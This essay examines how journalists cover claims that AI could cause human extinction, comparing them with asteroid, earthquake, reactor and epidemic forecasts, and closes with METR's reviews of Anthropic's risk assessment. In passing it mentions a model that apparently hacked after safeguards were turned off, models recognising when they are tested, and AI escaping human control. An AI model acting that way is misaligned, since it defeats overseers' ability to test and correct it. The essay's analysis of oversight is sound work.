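He also questions some of the claims himself. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time, had they been paying attention. Reports that the AI had "gone rogue" therefore obscured a failure by the company. This is a proper challenge to the evidence, but "had they been paying attention" concedes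 something to people who fear a loss of control, because they expect that humans will sometimes not be paying attention.

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is warning, which ideas shaped the warning and who pays for it. She traces hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk to money from three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She also notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Describing it as a small non-profit would mislead readers about its power. Readers also deserve to know whether three apparently separate experts depend on the same donor.

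Her most useful suggestion is to confront speakers with what they said before. She would ask Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whether he still thinks China would slow down if America did. That question tests a belief his policy depends on. Elsewhere she gives up on the argument too early. She writes that the scenarios are "riddled with holes" without saying what the holes are, and that their validity "hardly matters" by now, though it matters a great deal to anyone trying to decide whether to be afraid.

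Bode's strongest point is about the word "whistleblower". A whistleblower normally reveals something, and Bode finds Coxon's warning belated and "not particularly revelatory". He also argues that the press neglected more immediate problems, such as the Trump administration's dismissal of officials responsible for cybersecurity. Those dismissals are also relevant to the extinction claim, because a government without such officials would find it harder to deal with AI agents that break into computers.

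But Bode describes the warning inaccurately. He says that Coxon's main concern is that software "has gone sentient" and is already contemplating killing everyone. Coxon's quoted statements are mainly about future systems and don't depend on sentience. Bode also complains that no journalist asked Coxon whom he had voted for, but the answer couldn't show whether superintelligence is dangerous.

Bode reports that Coxon, on Fox News, agreed with President Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". To learn more about Coxon's method than his vote would reveal, an interviewer could have asked how he decides which doomsday scenarios to believe, and whether AI meets a standard that he thinks global warming doesn't.

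### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

People who distrust a speaker's motives usually point to money. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* made an early version of this argument in 2023, when newspapers were printing calls for a six-month pause and for air strikes on rogue data centres.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the argument most carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Coxon had said that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a statement can be both a warning and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history. Serazio jokes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He says the warning works as a pitch whether or not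 the speaker intends it to, and he grants that the risk may be real.

Serazio explains how a warning could help a company, but he doesn't show that warnings do help, and some of his own evidence suggests they don't. He calls AI "deeply unpopular", and telling people that a product might kill their children seems unlikely to make it more popular. He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and he found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. When the companies pay for advertising, they apparently promote uses such as help with book clubs and fan letters. They may be aiming the warnings at investors and the commercials at the public, but a reporter would want to check that with some investors.

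Others think the industry wants regulation that would keep out competitors. Bode expects "protectionist" AI laws in 2027. Bonilla (2026), at the opposite end of politics, writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that monitors the media for liberal bias. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, he accuses ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears in aid of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own advantage. He credits CBS with letting viewers decide for themselves.

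Newport suspects that quasi-religious belief, rather than greed, drives Anthropic and OpenAI. He argues that the danger comes mainly from AI agents that have hacking tools and run for days without supervision. Most customers don't need such agents, so he thinks the companies could stop developing them with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because they believe superintelligence will heal the world or destroy it, though he admits that he isn't certain.

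Serazio and Newport both wrote about the September warning, but one takes it as a sign of commercial calculation and the other thinks the companies are acting "outside market interest". They can't both be right about the main motive, although different people in a company may have different motives. The disagreement also shows how little evidence it takes to suggest a motive. Both writers inferred one that would explain the companies' behaviour, whereas real evidence would be something like an internal email about using talk of doom to attract investors.

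Newport also has an objection to the extinction claim itself that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he adds that language models are only one kind of AI and have little to do with the systems that beat people at games or drive cars. A reporter could put both points to Hubinger and get an answer about the technology.

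News organisations also have a financial motive. According to Weiss-Blatt, a Guardian journalist said in 2023 that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best cases. If a financial motive makes a researcher's warning suspect, it also makes an editor's decision to print that warning suspect.

### Did Coxon give up his shares?

Coxon had no vested shares in Anthropic to give up, although the headline says he "gave up his equity". The text is more exact. Mills reports there that employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, meaning that they become the employee's to keep, and that Coxon left after four. He still made a sacrifice, because he could have had the shares by waiting two more months, but Mills doesn't say how large it was.

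Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a fair answer to the suspicion that he was promoting his former employer, but he still has a financial interest through his shares in OpenAI. Bode writes that Coxon had already made "a small fortune" but gives no amount or source.

Coxon's OpenAI shares could bias him either way. If Serazio is right that talk of extinction advertises the technology, the warning could raise their value. But Coxon had also suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and a ban would probably lower it. A reporter could ask him how many shares he has and whether he plans to sell them. The answers would help readers decide how much to trust his account of what goes on inside the companies.

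### What a motive can and can't show

If a smoke alarm salesman tells you that your kitchen wiring is dangerous, you have good reason not to take his word for it. But if he then shows you a scorched wire, his commission no longer matters much, because you can see the wire yourself.

Probability makes the first half of this more precise. When someone gives a warning, the odds that the danger is real should change by this factor:

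P(they would warn if the danger is real) / P(they would warn if it isn't)

If a careful witness would warn you 80% of the time when a danger is real and 20% when it isn't, their warning multiplies the odds of danger by 4. An estimate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, should then rise to about 17%. If a witness who profits from alarm would warn you 80% of the time when the danger is real and 70% when it isn't, their warning multiplies the odds by only about 1.14, and the same 5% estimate should rise to just 5.7%.

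If the witness would give the same warning either way, the factor is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make testimony worthless, but it doesn't make it evidence of safety. A columnist who shows that an AI company profits from warnings gives readers a reason to ignore the company's word, which leaves their estimate of the risk unchanged.

Readers can examine the steps of an argument for themselves. If Hubinger explained why a self-improving AI would escape control, his explanation would be just as good or bad if a novelist gave it. Some of its premises might still rest on testimony, for instance about how an unreleased model behaves, and his employer's interests matter for those until someone outside the company can test the model.

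The same applies to people who dismiss the danger. An executive who says AI is safe may also own shares, and a professor who has called the risk absurd for ten years would find it embarrassing to change position. Weiss-Blatt's advice to ask what motivates sweeping predictions covers them too, although nearly all her examples are people who issue warnings.

### Does the press take the warnings too lightly?

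Other critics think journalists aren't alarmed enough. After the May 2023 extinction statement, CNN's media newsletter asked whether people were taking such warnings seriously enough. On this view, if hundreds of experts say that something could kill everyone, the press should make it the main news rather than treat it as a curiosity or a business story.

The later coverage partly supports this complaint. Coxon had just said that the human race might die, but Axios filed Mills's interview with him under "Business" and led with his shares. Two of the fifteen articles examined earlier were mainly about why his posts had spread. Coxon himself objected to being treated as an oddity. He told Mills that the word "doom" was "kind of silly", since serious leaders in the industry have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

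But more prominent coverage isn't necessarily better. A newspaper could give its whole front page to Coxon's warning without asking a single question about it. The story was also prominent for a while, since by Bonilla's account ABC and NBC both led their evening news with it in mid-September. The complaint is stronger when it is about effort. An outlet that believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying would presumably assign several reporters to find out where the 10% came from.

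Two assessments of the September coverage avoid choosing between alarm and dismissal. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) wrote in The Irish Times that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". On the public radio programme On the Media on 18 September, host Brooke Gladstone and Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker discussed how some accounts maximise AI's power, others minimise it, and both risk misunderstanding the technology and what to do about it (WNYC, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*).

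By December, some columnists were losing patience with the warnings. In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, also in The Irish Times, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) complains that none of those who warn can point to specific projects or companies to shut down, or individuals to punish. Forlini made much the same complaint in September. A photo caption with the column describes an appeal from technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers) as that week's "doomsday klaxon". But this encryption is a specific remedy for a specific weakness, and it has little to do with extinction. Judging all such warnings by their tone makes it easy to miss one that people could act on.

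### When is balance false?

Reporters who don't want to judge an argument can quote someone on each side. This usually looks fair, but it can mislead readers if the evidence strongly favours one side. The classic study of the problem, *Balance as Bias* (2004) by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, examined coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal.

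The researchers sorted news articles by how they treated the human contribution to warming:

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 53% |
| Included both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35% |
| Presented only doubts about it | 6% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 6% |

By then, climate scientists broadly agreed that people were contributing to global warming. Readers of the first group of articles could easily have thought that scientists were evenly split, even if each article quoted everyone accurately.

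The criticism that quoting both sides hides a consensus doesn't apply easily to AI and extinction, because experts are divided, as the 2023 AI Impacts survey showed. Quoting only a worried researcher, or letting one critic speak for the whole field, would mislead readers more than quoting one worried researcher and one calm one.

Featuring two speakers can still misrepresent the disagreement. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. If a programme invites one guest who expects certain doom and another who considers the idea ridiculous, it leaves out the researcher who gives the survey's typical answer of 5%. Viewers may think they must choose between the two guests.

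False balance is easier to spot in the individual steps of the argument than in its conclusion. AI systems have misbehaved in tests, so a guest who flatly denies it shouldn't get equal time on that point. Neither should a guest who says today's systems could already escape human control for good, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that they can't. Experts disagree much more about whether future systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, so it makes sense to let both sides argue those steps at length.

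Balance in news coverage shouldn't depend only on how many experts take each side. Most AI researchers haven't studied epidemics or the history of war, so even if a large majority of them agreed, that would be weak evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A common objection to covering extinction claims is that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes. IAPP's *'Extinction risks' of AI deflect attention from real concerns with technology* summarises a column in which Parmy Olson of Bloomberg makes this objection and says the leading developers benefit because fear stifles competition. Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy as existing harms. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says existential claims may create a smokescreen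 for such dangers, intentionally or not.

This is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich did so in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about various risks.

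Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Across the experiments, people were also much more worried about the immediate harms than about the existential ones.

Worrying about one danger doesn't seem to reduce people's worry about another, at least over the course of a survey. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. But the participants read a few headlines, whereas the public in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks.

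Stilgoe's smokescreen could also form in newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time and which the experiments didn't examine. In the 27-country news sample that Allaham and colleagues collected, societal harms appeared about seven times as often as existential risks, so there was little sign that extinction was crowding them out. But that sample ends in October 2024. Researchers could check whether the warnings of 2026 changed anything by comparing how many articles and committee hearings dealt with fraud and deepfakes before and after Coxon resigned.

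## How are asteroid, earthquake, reactor and epidemic warnings questioned?

Experts in several older fields also put odds on disasters, and reporters have to judge them. Four examples can be compared with AI: asteroid alarms in 1998 and 2025, a forecast of an earthquake in Missouri in 1990, a 1975 study of nuclear accidents, and a March 2020 model of the Covid-19 epidemic. For each, it helps to ask whether the forecasters gave a mechanism and published their method, whether an independent body checked it, how the number changed as evidence came in, and what reporters asked.

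### The asteroid alarm of March 1998

On 11 March 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden, who ran the office that collects asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union, announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028. It seemed to be about a mile across. Marsden's best estimate was that it would pass about 46,000 km from the Earth's centre, roughly an eighth of the way to the moon. According to a note to the press, a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question", and news media around the world reported the story.

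The alarm lasted about a day. Astronomers in California found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, and the longer track put the closest approach at about 960,000 km, well beyond the moon. Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also calculated that the chance of a collision had been practically zero even on the earlier observations. Calculating that probability before the announcement would have been enough to prevent the alarm, but Marsden had published a distance without one. A reporter who asked for the probability, and for the name of a second person who had calculated it, might have held the story until the next day.

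Astronomers changed their procedures afterwards. The International Astronomical Union set up a voluntary review, in which a few specialists would check a worrying calculation before anyone announced it. In 1999 a conference in Turin adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It combines the probability of an impact with the energy the impact would release, and gives the result as a whole number:

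| Torino number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | a routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | a close approach that merits astronomers' attention |
| 5–7 | a threatening close approach |
| 8–10 | a certain collision, with damage ranging from local (8) to global (10) |

Reporters can use the Torino scale to quickly tell a routine asteroid discovery from an emergency. The first version described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", which worried people about objects that would almost certainly miss, so astronomers softened the wording in 2005.

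### Why the odds for 2024 YR4 rose before they fell

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, halved the next day, and fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

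The odds of a collision often rise at first even for an asteroid that is going to miss, but many headlines reported each rise as if the danger were growing. Suppose early observations show that the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line of 100 equal segments, and the Earth fills one of them. The chance of a collision is then 1 in 100. If better observations rule out 67 segments and the Earth is in one of the 33 that remain, the chance rises to 1 in 33, or about 3%, although the asteroid's course hasn't changed. If further observations narrow the line to 10 segments and the Earth isn't in any of them, the chance drops to zero.

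Now imagine 100 different asteroids that all start at 1%. At the first narrowing, about 67 of them drop to zero and 33 rise to 3%. Of those 33, one will hit and 32 will miss. The average stays at 1% throughout:

(67 × 0% + 33 × 3.03%) / 100 = 1%

A jump from 1% to 3% therefore means a collision is more likely than it seemed, but it gives no reason to expect another jump. The same rule applies to any careful forecaster, who should already be more worried now if they expect, on balance, to be more worried next year.

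Reporters could get this explanation at the time because the European Space Agency published it alongside its own odds, which peaked at 2.8%. A group in Italy ran a third calculation. All three used the same public observations, so comparing them tested the arithmetic but not the measurements. Even so, a reporter who sees independent teams arrive at 2.8% and 3.1% has good reason to trust the number.

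### A 50% chance of an earthquake in Missouri

Iben Browning's earthquake forecast gave a place, a date, a size, a mechanism and a probability, so it was more complete than almost any extinction claim, but it was baseless. In a US Geological Survey circular, *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) traced how it became believable to much of the press and the public.

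Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, sold a newsletter for $225 a year. He gave a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the New Madrid region on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. The region had produced three very large earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. The moon and sun slightly stretch solid rock, just as they raise tides in the sea, and Browning argued that an unusually high tide could set off a fault that was already close to breaking.

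That sounds reasonable, and seismologists had been testing the idea since the 19th century. The most careful studies found no meaningful link between tides and earthquakes. In October 1990 a working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a board of scientists that advises the Geological Survey, tested Browning's version using his own method for calculating tides:

- The tide due in December 1990 was only 1.006 times as strong as one in December 1982, and slightly weaker than one in December 1964. Neither had brought a significant earthquake.
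- Such tides change the stress in the rock by about 0.3 millibars, which is less than ordinary changes in air pressure often do.
- Browning thought the same long tidal cycle had helped to cause the earthquakes of 1811–12, but the cycle peaked in 1812–14, after they had begun.

The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two-day period was about 1 in 60,000, so Browning's 50% was 30,000 times as high. His forecast also covered somewhat smaller earthquakes and a few more days, but that doesn't come close to explaining the difference. Seismologists also gave a probability of 50%, but for an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within the next 15 to 30 years. Anyone who heard both figures without the time periods could think that Browning and the seismologists agreed.

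Browning also gave odds of roughly 50% each for large earthquakes in Tokyo and California. A memo by one of his supporters said there was an 87% probability that at least one of the three would happen. This is easy to reproduce:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

The multiplication assumes that the three earthquakes were independent, which is odd when the same tide was supposed to trigger all of them. More importantly, nobody could say where the three 50% figures came from, even though the 87% looks calculated.

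### How the press spread Browning's forecast

On 28 November 1989 a Memphis newspaper, The Commercial Appeal, introduced Browning as "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake", according to Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"*. Someone in the audience had taped the talk where he supposedly made this prediction. Browning had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, around 16 October. About 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 happen every year, or roughly two a week, so his forecast was almost certain to come true. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported the tape's contents almost eleven months after the Memphis article appeared.

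Meanwhile, David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, vouched for Browning's record. On 21 July 1990 the Post-Dispatch ran the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and the Associated Press sent the story to newspapers throughout the region. Stewart said he neither endorsed nor rejected the forecast, but that nobody could ignore a man who had "hit several home runs".

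Reporters quoted critics such as Robert Herrmann of Saint Louis University, who had called the forecast "alarmist and irresponsible" as early as January. But because Stewart supported the forecast, the story looked like a reasonable debate between two schools of science. Spence and colleagues write that reporters used most scientists only to add authenticity to news of the forecast, when they could have asked them to test its basis. Asking whether earthquakes had followed earlier tides of the same strength would have been enough to expose the problem.

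The scientists were partly to blame. Emergency officials asked the evaluation council to assess the forecast in May 1990, but it declined because it considered the forecast scientifically insignificant. After the Geological Survey asked again on 20 September, the working group wrote its report in less than two weeks, so it could have finished before the July headline. Scientists also gave the press a confusing message, saying that nobody can predict earthquakes but that a damaging one is always possible. Many people took the second half to mean that Browning might be right. On 26 September a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the area, and national magazines picked up the story, although about twenty other earthquakes of that size had occurred there since 1900.

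Coverage turned sceptical between 18 and 21 October. Newspapers widely reported the working group's findings, which came out on the 18th. On the 21st, William Allen of the Post-Dispatch, who had also written the July article, and Lee Hancock of The Dallas Morning News revealed that Stewart had publicised a psychic's forecast of a North Carolina earthquake in the 1970s. This was fair to report because Stewart's support was the main reason for taking Browning seriously, but it had no bearing on the argument about tides, which the working group had already addressed.

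NBC then broadcast an interview in which Browning repeated his odds, followed by a drama about an earthquake destroying Los Angeles. More schools announced they would close. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on earthquake insurance, and more than 200 news organisations sent reporters to New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people. The editor of The Paducah Sun, in Kentucky, was so troubled by the panic that he banned earthquake stories from his newspaper for the last week.

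The forecast earthquake did not happen on 3 December, and no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December. This was weaker evidence that Browning was wrong than most people thought, because a 50% forecast should fail half the time, and three independent 50% forecasts will all fail one time in eight. The tides of 1964 and 1982 were better evidence against him, and that evidence was available before he made the forecast.

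Spence and colleagues aren't neutral, since two of the four, Herrmann and Arch Johnston, had publicly opposed the forecast. They suggest that people in Memphis stayed calmer because Memphis State University, where Johnston ran the earthquake centre, kept explaining why Browning was wrong, though they call this a subjective impression. They also criticise their own profession, and their chronology includes hundreds of press cuttings that anyone can check.

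### Fault trees and the odds of a reactor accident

Unlike Browning's forecast, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used a method so elaborate that even experts struggled to follow it. The American government commissioned the study, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. No large commercial reactor of the kind he studied had ever melted down, so his team couldn't count past disasters and instead estimated a reactor's risk by analyzing its parts.

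The team began with a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each safety system works, such as whether the electricity stays on, the emergency pumps start and the building holds in the radiation. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident. To find the probability that a system fails, they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the faults that could cause it. If either of two faults is enough to stop the system, one adds their probabilities (a close approximation when both are small). If it takes both faults, one multiplies the probabilities. The team took many of the basic figures from industry's experience with pumps, valves and switches.

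The Reactor Safety Study concluded that the core of a reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors, this means a chance of 1 in 200 each year. The study found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more was about one in a million per year. The executive summary compared this with the chance that a meteorite would kill as many. The comparison was easy to quote, but it counted only deaths soon after an accident, not deaths from cancers that would appear years later.

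In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review, which appeared in September 1978. Lewis's group considered the trees a real advance and wanted regulators to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". It cited thin data, some questionable statistics, and writing so obscure that other experts had trouble retracing the calculations. It also called the executive summary a poor description of the study.

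One difficulty was common causes, single events that knock out several systems together. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, and each fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But if whatever stops the first pump also stops the second in one out of ten cases, both will fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through cables and disabled several safety systems at once.

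The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a minor fault that the operators misunderstood. The accident embarrassed people who had quoted the meteorite comparison, but it supported the study's analysis of how accidents happen. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes added more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. Asking which kind of accident contributed most to the total risk would have given a reporter in 1975 more useful information than the total itself.

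### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on how to slow the spread of Covid-19. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people didn't change their behaviour, which it called unlikely. It also projected about 250,000 British deaths if the government only tried to limit the epidemic's effects, for instance by isolating the sick and protecting the old, and far fewer if it tried to stop the spread altogether.

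The mechanism was clear, and a reporter with a calculator could check the size of the first figure. The report assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start, that 81% of people would catch the virus in the end, and that 0.9% of those would die. For about 65 million people:

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

This is close to 510,000, and the difference comes from details such as age. The calculation also shows which assumptions to ask about. For example, if the virus killed 0.3% of the people it infected, the toll would be a third as high.

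Many of the first news reports said that the figure of 500,000 deaths assumed nobody would do anything to stop the epidemic. People dropped that condition as they repeated the figure, and "Ferguson predicted 500,000 deaths" became a common way of saying that he had got it badly wrong. On 25 March he told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 now that the country was in lockdown. Some commentators said he had cut his forecast by 96%. He replied that his view of the virus hadn't changed. The first figure was for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop, and the second was for one under lockdown.

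Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths was a better example of how he could be wrong than his larger figure. The condition for the lower estimate was met, but it proved too low, as hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 on 25 April. The larger figure is almost impossible to test, because people began to stay at home before the law required it, and no country let the virus spread while its people carried on as usual.

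The report listed its main assumptions, but Ferguson's team hadn't released the computer code, which he described as thousands of undocumented lines he had written more than 13 years earlier for influenza. A tidied version came out at the end of April. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge ran it and got results close to those in the report. This showed that the team had described its calculations honestly, but not that the assumptions were right. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, using their own model, projected about 350,000 deaths for an uncontrolled British epidemic, with a range of 170,000 to 480,000.

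In a later, less favorable test, Wouter Edeling and colleagues found in 2021 that 19 of the Imperial code's 940 adjustable inputs mattered most. They found that uncertainty about those 19 could grow by up to 300% in the results. The model also fitted the observed deaths poorly.

### How long the checks took

| Warning | Mechanism | Was the method public? | Independent check | How the number changed | What reporters did |
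|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 XF11 | gravity | the observations were, but no probability came with them | within a day | to practically zero | printed the warning first |
| 2024 YR4 | gravity | yes | from the start | 1% to 3.1% to 0.004% | reported each rise, often without explaining it |
| Browning | tides trigger faults | only in fragments | almost 11 months after the first press reports | never | quoted both sides and seldom tested the mechanism |
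| Reactor Safety Study | chains of equipment failures and mistakes | yes, but hard to follow | after three years | Lewis's group widened the uncertainty | often quoted the meteorite comparison |
| Imperial College | infection from person to person | assumptions yes, code later | after about ten weeks | it didn't, though many people thought so | often dropped the condition |

A reporter could have consulted an independent calculation on the day the story broke only in the case of 2024 YR4. In the other cases, the check came after the number was well known. The entries in the last column are less certain than those in the other columns. Spence and colleagues collected the coverage of Browning systematically, but the other entries describe common patterns that may not hold for every outlet.

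The study of four American newspapers showed a different failure in coverage of global warming, where journalists often balanced a broad consensus against a few dissenters. Journalists did much the same with Browning's earthquake forecast, even though nearly every seismologist rejected it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

No AI system has ever wiped out humanity, so there are no past cases to count. That alone doesn't rule out a useful estimate, because Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument is built much like an event tree. Rasmussen could look up how often a pump fails, but there are no records of how often a misaligned superintelligence tries to seize power or how often people stop it, so Carlsmith had to use his own judgement. Common causes are a problem for his estimate too.

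Researchers also have no agreed model of the extinction risk from AI. NASA and the European Space Agency put the peak risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 at 3.1% and 2.8%, and the two models of an uncontrolled British epidemic gave 510,000 and 350,000 deaths. But when reviewers assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps, David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%, more than three million times as high. A Torino scale for AI would give a 0 or an alarming number depending on whose probability it used.

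An asteroid also stays the same while astronomers study it, so a photograph from 1990 helped to settle where 1997 XF11 would be in 2028. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a test of last summer's system may reveal little about next summer's. Asteroids don't react to being observed, but Jacob Coxon and others report that AI models can detect when someone is testing them. AI resembles an epidemic more than an asteroid in that warnings may lead people to take precautions, which then make the warnings look exaggerated. When people repeat a forecast of what happens if nobody slows down AI development, they can leave out the "if" just as easily as they did with Ferguson's forecast.

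Finally, much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies. Outsiders need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models. By contrast, anyone with the right software could calculate the orbit of 2024 YR4 from public observations. Browning was secretive, but the working group could refute him without his help because data on the tides are public too.

These differences make an extinction claim harder to check, but they don't make it resemble Browning's forecast. Seismologists almost unanimously rejected that forecast because its mechanism had failed specific tests. AI experts are divided over the extinction claim, and nobody has found a test nearly as decisive for the most disputed steps of the argument.

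### Does AI have an independent check?

The nearest counterpart is METR, a non-profit research organisation in California that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the dangers of its own models. Its case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. In a section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviews the assessment.

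Critics can attack a numbered claim, which is a big advantage over a percentage in a social media post. But the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which nobody can multiply along a branch as Rasmussen did with the failure probabilities of pumps.

METR published its review of this part on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,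 covered both points in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

Lewis's group did much the same in 1978, when it objected to the confidence attached to the estimated odds of a reactor accident without rejecting the odds themselves. If people are safe mainly because AI models are too weak, they will become less safe as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

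The review was also limited, as METR stated at the top. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to black out any part of the review or stop its publication, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified some points, but didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic's veto would be a bigger problem if the review were favourable, because readers couldn't know whether the company had blocked less favourable ones. This review was critical, so the veto is less of a reason to doubt it.

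METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was also critical. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument, in an earlier assessment, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In the spring of 2026, METR also ran a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

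In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would bar someone from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

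The point about power is the strongest of these. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withdraw its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study when Lewis's group found fault with it, but METR can only publish. The social ties are a reason to look for signs of leniency, though there aren't many in a review that described a company's case as far from adequate. Lewis's group wasn't fully independent either, since the commission that had published the study appointed it.

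Anthropic gave METR more access, including extensive private data, for two further documents published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. This is evidence about recursive self-improvement, the step that worries Evan Hubinger most. But Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

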